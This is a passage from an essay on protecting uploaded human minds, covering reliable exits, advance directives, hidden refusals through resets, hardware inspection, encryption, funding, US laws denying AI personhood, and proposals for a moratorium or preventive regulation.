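For the weekend accident, *D* is 60,000 hours. An exit that works 99% of the time and takes an hour to reach cuts the expected ordeal to about 601 hours, or 25 days. Almost all of that comes from the 1% of cases in which the exit fails. Making the exit reachable in a minute would save less than an hour, whereas raising reliability to 99.9% would cut the total to about two and a half days. A builder should therefore put more effort into making the exit reliable than into making it quick.

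An opt-out protects an emulated mind against accidents and indifference. It does little for the reader who feared a billion years of deliberate torment, because a sadist would leave it out.

An exit also bears on the argument that living forever would be bad even in comfort. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a Janáček opera who has reached the age of 342 by taking an elixir. She has become bored and cold, and refuses to take any more. Williams thinks "categorical desires", such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, give people a reason to stay alive. He argues that someone whose character stays the same will eventually exhaust these desires and become indifferent to everything. If her character changes enough to supply new ones, it is unclear why she should now look forward to that later person's life.

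According to IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, Samuel Scheffler objects that this reasoning applies just as much to a very long life, so it is not really about immortality. That makes it more relevant to emulations, because one running at 1,000 times human speed could reach Elina's age of 342 in about four months.

Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, notes that most critics have rejected Williams's arguments. One common reply is that people do not tire of good meals, music or friends if they leave enough time between them. If Williams is right, however, a person eventually has a reason to die, and Elina could act on it by refusing the elixir. She would have been far worse off if somebody had forced her to drink it. With a working exit, the prospect of boredom is no longer a good reason to refuse a long life, though someone indifferent to everything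 might not make the effort to leave.

Another possible cure for boredom is to edit the mind so that it no longer feels bored. Late in the novel, after seven thousand years, a version of Durham sees everything he has built falling apart and decides to kill himself. Maria Deluca, a programmer who once worked for him, tells him that he can choose how he feels about his past. His face freezes for a moment, then he beams at her like a child and agrees to go on. She wonders whether he has healed himself or has died and left her a companion with his memories. Williams's argument raises the same doubt about anyone who acquires new desires by becoming a very different person. An operator who offers a despairing emulation this treatment instead of deletion should warn it that it might not survive the treatment either.

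### Limits set before the scan

A patient can write an advance directive telling doctors how to treat her if she can no longer speak for herself. Someone who plans to be uploaded could write one for her operator. It might set the highest speed at which he may run her alone, the number of instances he may start, and what he should do if she wakes up damaged. It should give durations in subjective time, so that they mean the same thing at any speed. At 1,000 times human speed, "Pause me if I go two days without speaking to anyone" would take effect after less than three minutes of real time, so software would have to carry it out.

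A directive matters most when the emulation cannot ask for anything, for example because it wakes up without a working body or is too confused to find the opt-out menu. The operator can also read a directive before starting the first instance, which is the only time to respect a wish never to be run.

A person writing an opt-out directive can safely restrict the operator, but she should be much more careful about restricting her emulation. Durham expected his Copy to panic and regret the decision before accepting it, so he removed the exit to get it through the panic. Unlike a man who gives his cigarettes to a friend for a week and suffers the craving himself, the flesh-and-blood Durham suffered nothing, because by then the Copy's future was no longer his. If a scan destroys the woman's brain, nobody stays outside to benefit from the restriction, but she still cannot know beforehand what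 waking up will be like. A reasonable rule would let her directive delay the emulation's deletion but leave the emulation free to pause at any time.

Events that nobody expected can also complicate a directive. In the novel, Durham promises to wake Maria's Copy only if the artificial planet she helped design fails. He wakes her anyway after seven thousand years, because the planet has produced intelligent life and he is sure she would want to see it. She is terrified and furious. Later she tells him that he had no right to wake her, but she is glad she saw it.

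Her gladness suggests that the promise was badly drafted, but it does not show that Durham was entitled to break it. He was guessing, and if he had guessed wrong, she would have had no way to go back. Patients often name someone to decide what their written instructions do not cover. An uploaded person should do the same and choose someone other than the operator.

The client could also try out her arrangements first. Later in the novel, Durham's girlfriend tells him that he was never a Copy. She had persuaded him to take the Copy's place, with his memory of agreeing suppressed, so that he would learn what he had been asking of the others. Nobody can do that at present, but the client could spend a week in a virtual-reality headset with the controls her emulation would have. This would be quite a good test of whether she can find the exit when she is upset, though a poor test of despair,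 because she could always take the headset off. Paul's exit is several menus deep, and he finds it only because he has watched earlier Copies use it.

### Deleting one instance

Deleting one instance of an emulation cannot be both harmless and a permanent way out if a backup can be restarted. An emulation that deletes itself on Tuesday, for example, may be restarted from Monday's backup. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an emulation can count as the survival of the person scanned, much like recovery from a coma. On a similar view, restarting the backup brings the same person back, so she has lost only a day but has not escaped. If the restarted emulation is someone else, Tuesday's deletion was a death, and the operator has put a new person in the same situation.

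Paul tries to think of shutting down as waking from a dream he will forget, then objects that a dream is not a life. The comparison fits him better than it would fit most emulations, because his original is alive to wake up. For an emulation with no original, no other instances and no backup, deletion is as much a death as an emulation can have.

Permanent deletion has to reach every copy. If there are *k* copies and each holder independently erases theirs with probability *c*, the chance that all of them are erased is *c*^*k*. With a 99% chance of erasing each copy, the chance that at least one survives is about 18% for 20 copies and 87% for 200. Limiting copies from the start is much easier than finding them afterwards. In the novel, Maria and Durham do this by marking their scans for exclusion from the computer network's hourly backups.

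Even a person's own later self may misuse an old file. Thomas Riemann, a rich Copy in the novel, keeps scans made on his deathbed in vaults in Geneva and New York, with only a vague idea of what they are for. Still tormented by guilt decades after killing a woman, he wakes one of them. It believes it is the flesh-and-blood Thomas, left to die in a hospice where no staff will answer. He hoped to watch it come to terms with the killing, but it only lies paralysed and afraid.

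Instances of one person may also disagree. If one of five hundred instances working as bookkeepers wants to end his life, he should be able to end his own instance, but erasing the saved state would remove the backup for the other 499. It seems fair to let him forbid starting new instances in the job he is leaving, since he knows what it is like, and to let the others keep their backup.

### Refusals that a reset hides

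Suppose a firm wants to fill 1,000 places with instances of one person, and 9 in 10 runs refuse on the first day. If every run were exactly alike, all of them would refuse or all would agree, but a different greeting or some random noise in the model might tip a few of them. With a refusal rate *r*, filling *N* places takes on average

N / (1 − r)

starts. Here that is 1,000 / 0.1, or 10,000 starts, of which 9,000 end in refusal. The firm resets each of these and tries again. On the second day an inspector could interview the whole workforce and find 1,000 people who all agreed to the job and have never heard of anyone refusing it.

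At the $10 a year assumed earlier for an emulation's hardware, the 9,000 wasted days would cost less than $250. The firm could also stop at the first instance that accepts, save it at the end of the day and make the other 999 from it. This would take about ten starts and hide only nine refusals, so an inspector looking for a large number of refusals would miss it, even though the refusal rate would still be 90%.

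Durham treats his earlier Copies in a similar way. He reruns them hundreds of times, changing their surroundings in the hope that one will want to stay. They have a working exit and still want to use it, but he starts them again. So an exit can work for each instance without stopping the operator from doing what every instance objected to.

A refusal has to apply to the saved state as well as to the instance that refuses. Otherwise, an operator could keep restarting the saved state until an instance agrees. An operator who wants to ask again should have to tell the new instance how many earlier ones refused and why, since informed consent surely includes knowing this. The firm may object that this would put people off, and it probably would, just as a tenant might reconsider on hearing that nine of the last ten tenants left within a day.

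### Minds that never ask

An operator can also leave the exit in place but alter the mind so that it never leaves. The fear conditioning that OpenMind used on Emma would do this, and contentment might work even better. Egan's character Peer, a Copy, loses the woman he loves and edits himself into a loop of about fifteen minutes, in which he climbs down an endless skyscraper. He has weakened his short-term memory so that he barely notices the repetition. He feels more at peace than before, and he does not know whether he arranged for the loop to end.

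Peer chose this for himself, and perhaps nobody should stop him. But a firm could do much the same to an emulated bookkeeper without his consent, and he would never complain. An outsider should therefore be suspicious of an exit that nobody uses. If 20 of one firm's 1,000 emulations leave in a year and none of another's do, the outsider should inspect the second firm first, even though it may be an excellent employer.

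An emulation cannot confirm that its exit works by testing it from inside, so someone outside has to test it. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, Maria's Copy wakes up and doubts where she is. Durham lets her run a calculation that should take years, and the answer appears at once. She replies that he could have frozen her while it ran, or made the answer up. Similarly, an emulation that presses the pause button and then sees that the clock has moved on an hour cannot be sure it was paused, because the operator also controls the clock.

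### Despair that may pass

Paul wants to die when he wakes up. After a shower, breakfast and a walk in the virtual sunshine, he is no longer sure. Real people change their minds too, so Bruno and colleagues advised a waiting period for patients who ask to die soon after developing locked-in syndrome.

Assisted-dying laws differ on how long a patient must wait. Oregon's law, in force since 1997, originally required every patient to ask twice, at least 15 days apart, but legislators later let doctors skip the wait for people likely to die before it ended. Canada requires the assessment to take at least 90 days if the patient's natural death is not reasonably foreseeable. The Netherlands sets no fixed wait, but the doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, and that the patient's suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement.

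These rules assume that the patient and the doctor experience time at the same rate. Paul runs 17 times slower than a biological brain, and other emulations might run much faster.

| Wait by the clock | At 1/17 of human speed | At human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 21 hours | 15 days | 41 years |
| 90 days | 5 days | 90 days | 246 years |

A waiting period meant to give the emulation time to reflect has to be measured in its subjective time. Pausing it for 15 days would not help, because it would wake up in the same despair. But the people who examine the request, look for a fault in the model or bring in a relative need real time. The operator can pause the emulation while they work, then run it in decent surroundings while it thinks.

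People usually object to waiting periods because the patient suffers through them. An operator has less excuse for letting an emulation suffer this way, because pausing it stops the pain and keeps every option open. The wait should therefore be longer for choices that are harder to reverse. An emulation should be able to refuse a task or pause immediately, and to be archived after a short wait. Deletion might reasonably require several subjective months.

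The opt-out could require a test of mental capacity for deletion but not for a pause, since a badly confused emulation has an especially strong need to pause. These tests usually assess whether a patient understands the decision, can weigh it, and can communicate a choice. The operator should not choose the examiner, because he could pick one who would treat the wish to leave as proof of confusion. He could also reset the emulation and repeat the interview until it failed, so the examiner would have to record every attempt.

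If a law strictly applied the Dutch condition of having no prospect of improvement, no emulation could ever meet it, because someone might always repair a stored file one day. Under a better rule, an emulation would meet the condition if nobody could offer a specific improvement within the time it is willing to wait.

### The burden of having the option

Everything so far assumes that having an exit can't make anyone worse off. The philosopher J. David Velleman disputes this in *Against the Right to Die* (1992). He argues that a right to die would harm some patients even if patients never made mistakes about whether to die.

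He takes the general point from the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. A union leader whose members will never accept a pay cut has a stronger bargaining position because he cannot agree to one. A night cashier who cannot open the safe is in less danger because robbers have no reason to threaten him. Someone invited to dinner can no longer just be absent, because he has to accept or decline. He may be right to accept and still wish he had not been invited.

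Velleman thinks that giving a patient the option of euthanasia takes away the possibility of "staying alive by default". Once she can choose to die, other people will see her survival as her own doing and may expect her to justify it. Her family bears much of the burden of keeping her alive, and she can guess what they are thinking even if they say nothing. If company is the main thing she has left to live for, and she fears losing their respect, she may reasonably decide to die even though she would have been happier without the choice. He adds that first asking whether she wants the option does not help, because the question also implies that she may have to justify staying alive.

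This could easily happen to an emulated mother whose daughter pays for her hardware. The daughter gets a bill every month, and both of them know that the mother could stop the bills by opting out.

But an emulation, unlike a patient, was never alive by default. Somebody has to decide to keep the machine running, so the question of whether the emulation is worth the money comes up with or without an exit. Taking the exit away would leave that decision entirely to whoever pays. Velleman's suggestion that doctors should perhaps be permitted to perform voluntary euthanasia, while patients have no right to receive it, also transfers badly. It would give the discretion to the operator or their staff, the people an exit is meant to protect the emulation from. Velleman does not weigh his argument against considerations on the other side, so he leaves the final balance open.

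His argument is more useful as a guide to design. *‘Alive by default’* (2019), a critical evaluation of it, describes the burden as falling on patients whom a new law makes eligible. If every emulation has an exit from the moment it starts, nobody is singled out by being offered one. The operator and the family should not be allowed to raise the subject, and money for the hardware should be set aside before the scan so that nobody has to pay each month to keep the emulation running. The argument also counts against software that pauses an emulation unless it asks every day to continue. Such a pause would be a sensible precaution during the first hours, when the emulation may be unable to speak, but later it would make the emulation decide every day whether to go on living.

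Schelling's reasoning also applies to operators. Durham would never have gone ahead without the exit as a last resort, and his Copy was trapped because he had the power to remove it. An operator who cannot disable the exit should find it easier to recruit volunteers than one who only promises not to disable it.

### Exits for chatbots

Some AI systems already have a simple exit. In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its Claude models end conversations in rare cases of persistent abuse. It said it was highly uncertain whether the models have any moral status, but added the feature as a precaution in case their welfare matters. The user could still open a new conversation at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, which resembles restarting an emulation from a saved state. The same year, Danielle Ensign, Henry Sleight and Kyle Fish gave a range of language models ways to leave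 conversations, and found that how often they left depended heavily on the model and the form of the exit. This work shows that a company can build an exit cheaply. It does not show that the models felt anything, since training could produce the same behaviour in a system with no experiences. It also cannot show how a human emulation would behave, because an emulation would have a person's fear of death and attachment to others.

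### Minimum conditions

An opt-out for an emulated person is real only if it meets at least these conditions.

1. The emulation can reach it in any state in which it might suffer, including without a working body. If it cannot ask, the limits in its advance directive take effect automatically.
2. It can pause immediately, without giving a reason, passing a test or waiting for permission.
3. A refusal carries over to the saved state, so nobody can restart the emulation in the same situation without telling it about earlier refusals.
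4. Someone other than the operator keeps a record of every start, copy, reset and deletion, and tests the exit from outside.
5. Nobody changes the emulation's wish to leave without its prior agreement.
6. Waiting periods and capacity tests apply only to choices that are hard to reverse. They run in subjective time, in decent surroundings, and end on a fixed date.
7. Permanent deletion covers every copy, and the emulation can see a list of who holds them.
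8. Nobody punishes an emulation for leaving, or asks it to justify staying.

A builder who cannot yet meet all eight should start with the pause and the refusal that carries over. The pause stops suffering while people work out what else to do. Without the carried-over refusal, an operator can undo every other choice on the list by loading an earlier saved copy of the mind.

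## Protecting an emulation from whoever controls the hardware

An operator who has promised to meet all eight conditions can still break them in private, because the emulation exists only on hardware he controls. Prisoners face a similar danger, but inspectors can arrive unannounced, count the inmates and look for bruises. Inspectors can learn far less from an emulation, because the operator can pause it, replace it with a contented copy or erase its memory of the past month before they reach the door. He can also hide a thousand other copies on a drive in the same room. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation lives through about 82 years between monthly inspections.

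### Balthasar and the genie

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski (2022) asks whether anyone may create a being this exposed. He starts from Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats each condition as a matter of degree. She is less vulnerable if several independent people could supply what she needs, if she needs it less, or if rules limit when he can refuse. An emulation is vulnerable on all three counts because it needs hardware to exist and gets it from one operator, who may answer to nobody.

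Chomanski then imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with good prospects. The genie would also implant a device that, for the rest of the child's life, lets a man called Balthasar, and no one else, change the child's moods, intelligence and personality, or kill it. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world always does what justice requires, but wrong if everyone there is selfish and often cruel. Real people fall in between, so Chomanski concludes that the answer depends mostly on what stops Balthasar from abusing the device. That makes vulnerability a problem for institutions more than for individual conscience, and the institutions have to work even when self-interested people run them.

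One could dispute his verdict on the just world. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill. On that view, a good operator owes his emulation both kind treatment and a way out of his power. This strengthens the case for institutions, but a builder who could start an emulation before any institution exists to protect it still has to decide by his own conscience whether to wait.

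Chomanski distrusts most of the institutions people usually suggest. Interest groups could capture a licensing board. Several studies found that child-protection investigations had no effect on children's well-being, and there is no agreed way to tell whether research ethics boards protect research subjects. He prefers competing protection agencies, which emulations would pay from their wages and could leave if the service was poor. Someone planning to be uploaded could sign up before her scan.

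Hiring an agency would work best for emulations that are already fairly well off. In the earlier example, an emulation that earns $20 a year spends $12 on hardware and training, which leaves $8 for everything else. A hundred thousand copies of one lawyer could hire a good agency for a dollar each, but a stolen copy earns nothing. An emulation can also hire an agency only if its operator lets it contact one, and the agency would need the backing of a court or police force to enter the operator's building. The weak evidence for ethics boards doesn't support using agencies instead, since equally imperfect people would staff them.

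### Inspecting private computers

Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could hold a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They suggest limiting the intrusion by using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the machine, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so everyone could check how it works.

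The authorities would first have to find the machines. At the power use assumed earlier, Lu and colleagues' simulation would draw about 4 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. Chomanski also mentions energy use as a way to find secret laboratories. But an emulation as efficient as a brain would draw about 20 watts, no more than a light bulb. Inspectors could therefore catch most early abuse by checking large data centres, but they would catch less as hardware became more efficient.

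An inspector that runs on the operator's computer is as exposed as the emulation it checks. The operator could show it a fake machine, or reset it until it reported nothing wrong. Publishing the source code would not prevent this, because outsiders could not tell whether the operator had run that code. The authorities would need to bring the inspector on their own sealed hardware, and even then they would have to make sure that the operator had connected every drive. An inspector intelligent enough to recognise torment might also be distressed by it, and would then need protection too.

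An inspector that forgets what it saw protects innocent owners but destroys the evidence against guilty ones. Courts could not convict anyone on the word of a witness that remembers nothing, so police would have to search again and keep what they found. If inspectors checked 10 million computers, 100 of which held an abused emulation, and raised a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks, they would accuse about 10,000 innocent owners and at most 100 guilty ones. If all 100 victims were in the 1,000 largest data centres, checking only those would produce about one false alarm.

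A yes-or-no verdict reveals little if the law fixes the question. If officials could choose their own questions, 20 yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick one name out of a million. Inspection also threatens the emulation's privacy, since an inspector with full access can read its thoughts. A contented emulation might prefer that the inspector talk to it and check the operator's records instead.

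It seems reasonable to inspect anyone licensed to run emulations, and to require a warrant to search other computers. This rule would miss a sadist with a small machine at home. That gap is tolerable while emulating a person takes a data centre, but people might judge differently once a 20-watt device could do it.

### Stolen minds

Bostrom and Shulman argue that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. The harm is similar, but the crime is much harder to notice. A kidnapped woman's family finds out that she is missing, but when someone copies an emulation, the original is still at her desk, so nobody calls the police. If a thief has a one in 1,000 chance of being caught, a 20-year sentence works out to an average of about a week in prison per theft.

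Treating the crime as theft would also fail to cover an operator who secretly copies his own workers, because he already has the files. A better law would forbid running a person without authorisation, whoever owns the file. Copying a file without running it harms nobody yet, but it should still be a lesser crime because it makes unauthorised running possible.

Suppose the police find a thousand stolen instances of one person running in a warehouse. Deleting them as contraband would kill the victims, and returning them to the "owner" might send them back to an abuser. Each instance also remembers owning the same house. The police could pause them immediately, but a court would then have to find them hardware, money and a legal status separate from the original's.

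### An independent guardian

Someone outside the firm has to speak for an emulation that cannot reach a court. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. But most uploaded people would be adults with their own opinions, so a guardian should usually act as an advocate who follows the emulation's instructions, and make decisions only when the emulation cannot. The guardian could also keep the operator's records and test the emulation's exits.

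A guardian will find it hard to complain about an operator who pays his salary. A court could appoint the guardian instead, and a levy on all operators could fund the salary. But a human guardian who works 2,000 hours a year for 500 emulated bookkeepers has only four hours a year for each, and if they run at 1,000 times human speed, each lives through 1,000 years in that year. To keep up, the guardian would have to run just as fast, which means being an emulation or some other program on somebody's hardware.

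Because emulated animals cannot hire anyone, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule could help an emulated person whose operator has silenced her. It would give many people a reason to look for abuse, but Chomanski admits that they would also profit when abuse occurred. He hopes that operators' liability insurers would limit that temptation.

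### Encrypting a mind

Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, proposed that emulated people should have legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, because the hardware is in a sense their body. He thought encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant hardware might help. Chomanski replies that ordinary, self-interested people would still have to enact and enforce these protections. Chomanski is right about ownership, but good encryption would keep working even if the operator ignored the law.

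A stored mind is easy to encrypt, but a processor normally has to decrypt it to run it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, but it is extremely slow. If it slowed Lu and colleagues' simulation by a factor of only 1,000, one subjective day would take about 178 years. A more practical method uses a chip that decrypts data only inside a sealed area. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, especially when they had physical access to the hardware, which the operator always has.

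Even perfect encryption would only stop the operator from reading the mind or editing it precisely. He could still switch it off, cut off its senses or fill its virtual room with noise. He might also start a second copy of the encrypted file, unless the chip required authorization from an outside registry to run it.

Encryption could also help an abuser who holds the key to keep inspectors out. The emulation can't be the only keyholder, since it could not use the key while paused. One solution is to divide the key among a guardian, a court and a relative, so that any two of them can unlock the file. If each has a 1% chance of losing their part, the chance of losing the emulation for good is about 0.03%. But any two of them could also conspire against the emulation.

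### Money for the electricity

An emulation whose daughter pays the bills depends on her as well as on the operator. In the television comedy *Upload*, the poorest residents of a digital afterlife can afford only two gigabytes of data a month. Bhargava's chapter about the series, also titled *Upload*, describes how they use up this allowance by thinking and then freeze until somebody pays.

A fund set aside before the scan could cover the cost. To last indefinitely, it needs to hold the yearly cost divided by the yearly return after inflation. At a 2% return, that is $500 if the cost is $10 a year, and $12 billion if it is $240 million a year, the electricity cost worked out earlier for present hardware. Even with cheap hardware, the fund could be lost to fraud, bankruptcy or confiscation. If the combined risk is 1% a year, the fund has only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

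The fund could also trap the person it supports. An operator paid for each year he runs her has a reason to ignore her wish to stop. The trustee should therefore let her take the money to another operator, and should stop the payments if she chooses to end her life. If the money runs out, archiving her is much better than deleting her.

American states already let people leave money in trust for a pet and name someone to enforce the terms. A beneficiary therefore does not have to be a legal person, but lawmakers would probably have to extend these rules to emulations.

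### Laws against AI personhood

By June 2026, however, at least nine state legislatures had introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho was first, in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reports that the Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

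Sponsors in other states have worried more about people using machines to escape responsibility. *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (Public Radio Tulsa, 2026) reports Cody Maynard's concern that a company might blame a car crash on its AI. In Tennessee, the sponsors' announcement mentioned AI chief executives and candidates (Tennessee House Republican Caucus, 2026, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*). A Kentucky lawmaker also wants to stop criminals from using AI as an excuse (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). The laws might apply to uploaded people, although none of these concerns is about them.

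The wording below comes from Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 5-346*, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), FastDemocracy's summary of the Tennessee act, and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*.

| State | Status | What cannot be a person | Would this include an emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | enacted 2022 | artificial intelligence, inanimate objects | probably |
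| North Dakota | enacted 2023 | artificial intelligence, inanimate objects | probably |
| Utah | enacted 2024 | artificial intelligence, inanimate objects | probably |
| Tennessee | enacted April 2026 | artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware, any machine | almost certainly |
| Ohio | pending in June 2026 | software or machines that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions | almost certainly |

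In the first three states, an emulation's lawyer could argue that its intelligence is not artificial because nobody designed its mind. She would then have to persuade the court that a computer running a person is not an inanimate object. Utah's law also defines a human being as a member of the species Homo sapiens, which a program is not. In Tennessee it would not matter whether the intelligence was artificial, because the act excludes any software program.

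Lawmakers could outlaw cruelty to emulations without making them legal persons, as they have with dogs. Ohio's bill is more dangerous than merely denying personhood because it declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. Unless a later law made an exception, a prosecutor could hardly argue that an emulation had suffered. The bill would also bar an emulation from owning property and assign whatever it earned to the person responsible for running it. Missouri senators have considered a similar bill, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

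The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court. Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill 94 to 2, but it seems not to have become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI rules. In the Regulatory Review article, Tony Rost objects that such laws close the question permanently, and proposes that they expire unless legislators renew them. "Permanently" is too strong, because legislators can repeal a law, but an emulation cannot vote, so other people would have to ask for the repeal.

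### Brain data and brain scans

Laws on neural data protect the person before she is uploaded. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which sells headsets that record brain signals, to delete the data it held on a former senator. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024.

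These laws cover data from a headset more clearly than they cover a brain scan. California's law covers information produced by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system, but a connectome records the structure of a brain that is no longer active. Colorado's wider category of biological data includes neural "properties" and "compositions", which could describe a connectome, but the law covers such data only if somebody uses it or intends to use it to identify a person. Chile's wording may be the most promising, since a lawyer could argue that the memories stored in a brain came from its activity.

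The American laws also give rights to living residents, so they probably no longer cover a woman after she dies, and they almost certainly don't cover her emulation. Lawmakers could fix much of this by covering brain structure explicitly and letting a person name someone to enforce her rights after death.

### The uploaded person as a product

In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin use *Upload* to show how existing law might treat an uploaded person. Nathan, the main character, accepts a company's terms while dying on a hospital trolley. His living girlfriend is the customer because she pays for the account, and he is the product, which she can have deleted. The company owns whatever he creates.

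Marinotti and Lubin connect this to real copyright law. The US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings, and a Chinese court gave Tencent the rights to stories written by a program the company had made. An emulated novelist's next book might therefore belong to nobody, or to her operator.

They also doubt that contract law would help. In California, they explain, a court will enforce a take-it-or-leave-it contract unless its terms are overly harsh or one-sided, even if the signer had little bargaining power. They expect a court that does not see Nathan as a person to overlook how harshly the terms treat him. But California courts judge a contract's fairness as of when it was signed, and Nathan was alive and legally a person then, so his family could argue that the terms were unfair to him. Winning might not help much, because cancelling the contract could also release the company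 from its duty to run him.

The activists in the series demand that everyone be able to upload, but nobody campaigns for the rights of those already uploaded. Marinotti and Lubin warn that a right to upload without such protections amounts to a right to enter a labour camp. It would be safer to settle what an uploaded person can own, refuse and take to court before making uploading cheap.

### A moratorium until 2050

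All these protections could fail, so some philosophers think it would be better not to create such minds yet. In his 2021 paper *Artificial Suffering*, Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium, initially until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He fears that machines could multiply suffering as evolution once did, on a larger scale and perhaps irreversibly. Nobody has a theory of suffering that applies to machines, so builders might not know whether they had created something that suffers.

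He wants researchers to use the time to learn how to prevent suffering. He thinks suffering has four necessary conditions: a being must be conscious, experience itself as a self, have states that feel bad to it, and be unable to see those states as mere representations in its mind. An engineer could therefore prevent suffering by reliably removing any one of them. This doesn't help much with an uploaded mind, because an accurate copy of a human brain would meet all four conditions, and removing one would produce someone very unlike the original.

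Chomanski objects that outlawing emulations would give up their possible benefits and could encourage black markets run by unscrupulous people. Metzinger says little about the good lives a ban might prevent, and he does not specify which experiments it would cover, so it is unclear whether anyone could keep improving the fruit fly model. Enforcement is another weakness, because a global ban would depend on political institutions that Metzinger doubts can deal rationally with such speculative risks.

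The objection about lost benefits is weaker for uploading than for most technologies. A preserved person could wait until 2050 without noticing, as long as her storage lasted, and nobody may be able to emulate her before then anyway. A broad ban would also stop research that is more likely to be useful sooner, such as work on fly and mouse brains. A narrower rule could allow scanning and small animal models but forbid running a whole human brain until it had a guardian, legal standing and a working exit. This rule would be easier to define than a broad ban. It would also be easier to enforce at first, because running a human brain would take a data centre.

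### Prevention without a ban

*Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, an essay published in 2026, argues that efforts to prevent digital minds can partly succeed without a ban, as vaccines can without eliminating a disease. It criticises the common argument that prevention requires a ban and should be abandoned because a universal ban is out of reach. Governments could tax AI systems according to how many markers of moral status they have, such as a body or the ability to keep learning. They could also make developers liable for mistreatment, require further tests of systems whose probability of moral status exceeds a set level, or license such systems only if they have exits and someone preserves their files.

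The aim is to make developers choose other designs. The essay argues that they need not lose much by switching, because a system with fewer markers may often do the job equally well. The builder of an emulation cannot remove the markers and still have an accurate copy, so a tax would push a firm to replace emulated bookkeepers with ordinary software, which it would probably prefer anyway. The tax would do little to deter a rich widow who wants her husband back, or an operator who moves abroad. The essay also warns that developers might hide markers to avoid the rules. With an emulation, that could mean editing the bookkeeper so that he no longer complains.

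Emulations might have to pay the tax themselves. One that could earn $20 a year by working around the clock, and pays $10 a year for its hardware, has to work 12 hours a day to cover that expense. If a tax added $5 a year to its running costs and its wage stayed the same, it would have to work 18. Charging the operator a fee for each new instance instead would avoid this and make it more expensive to use copies for an hour and then delete them.
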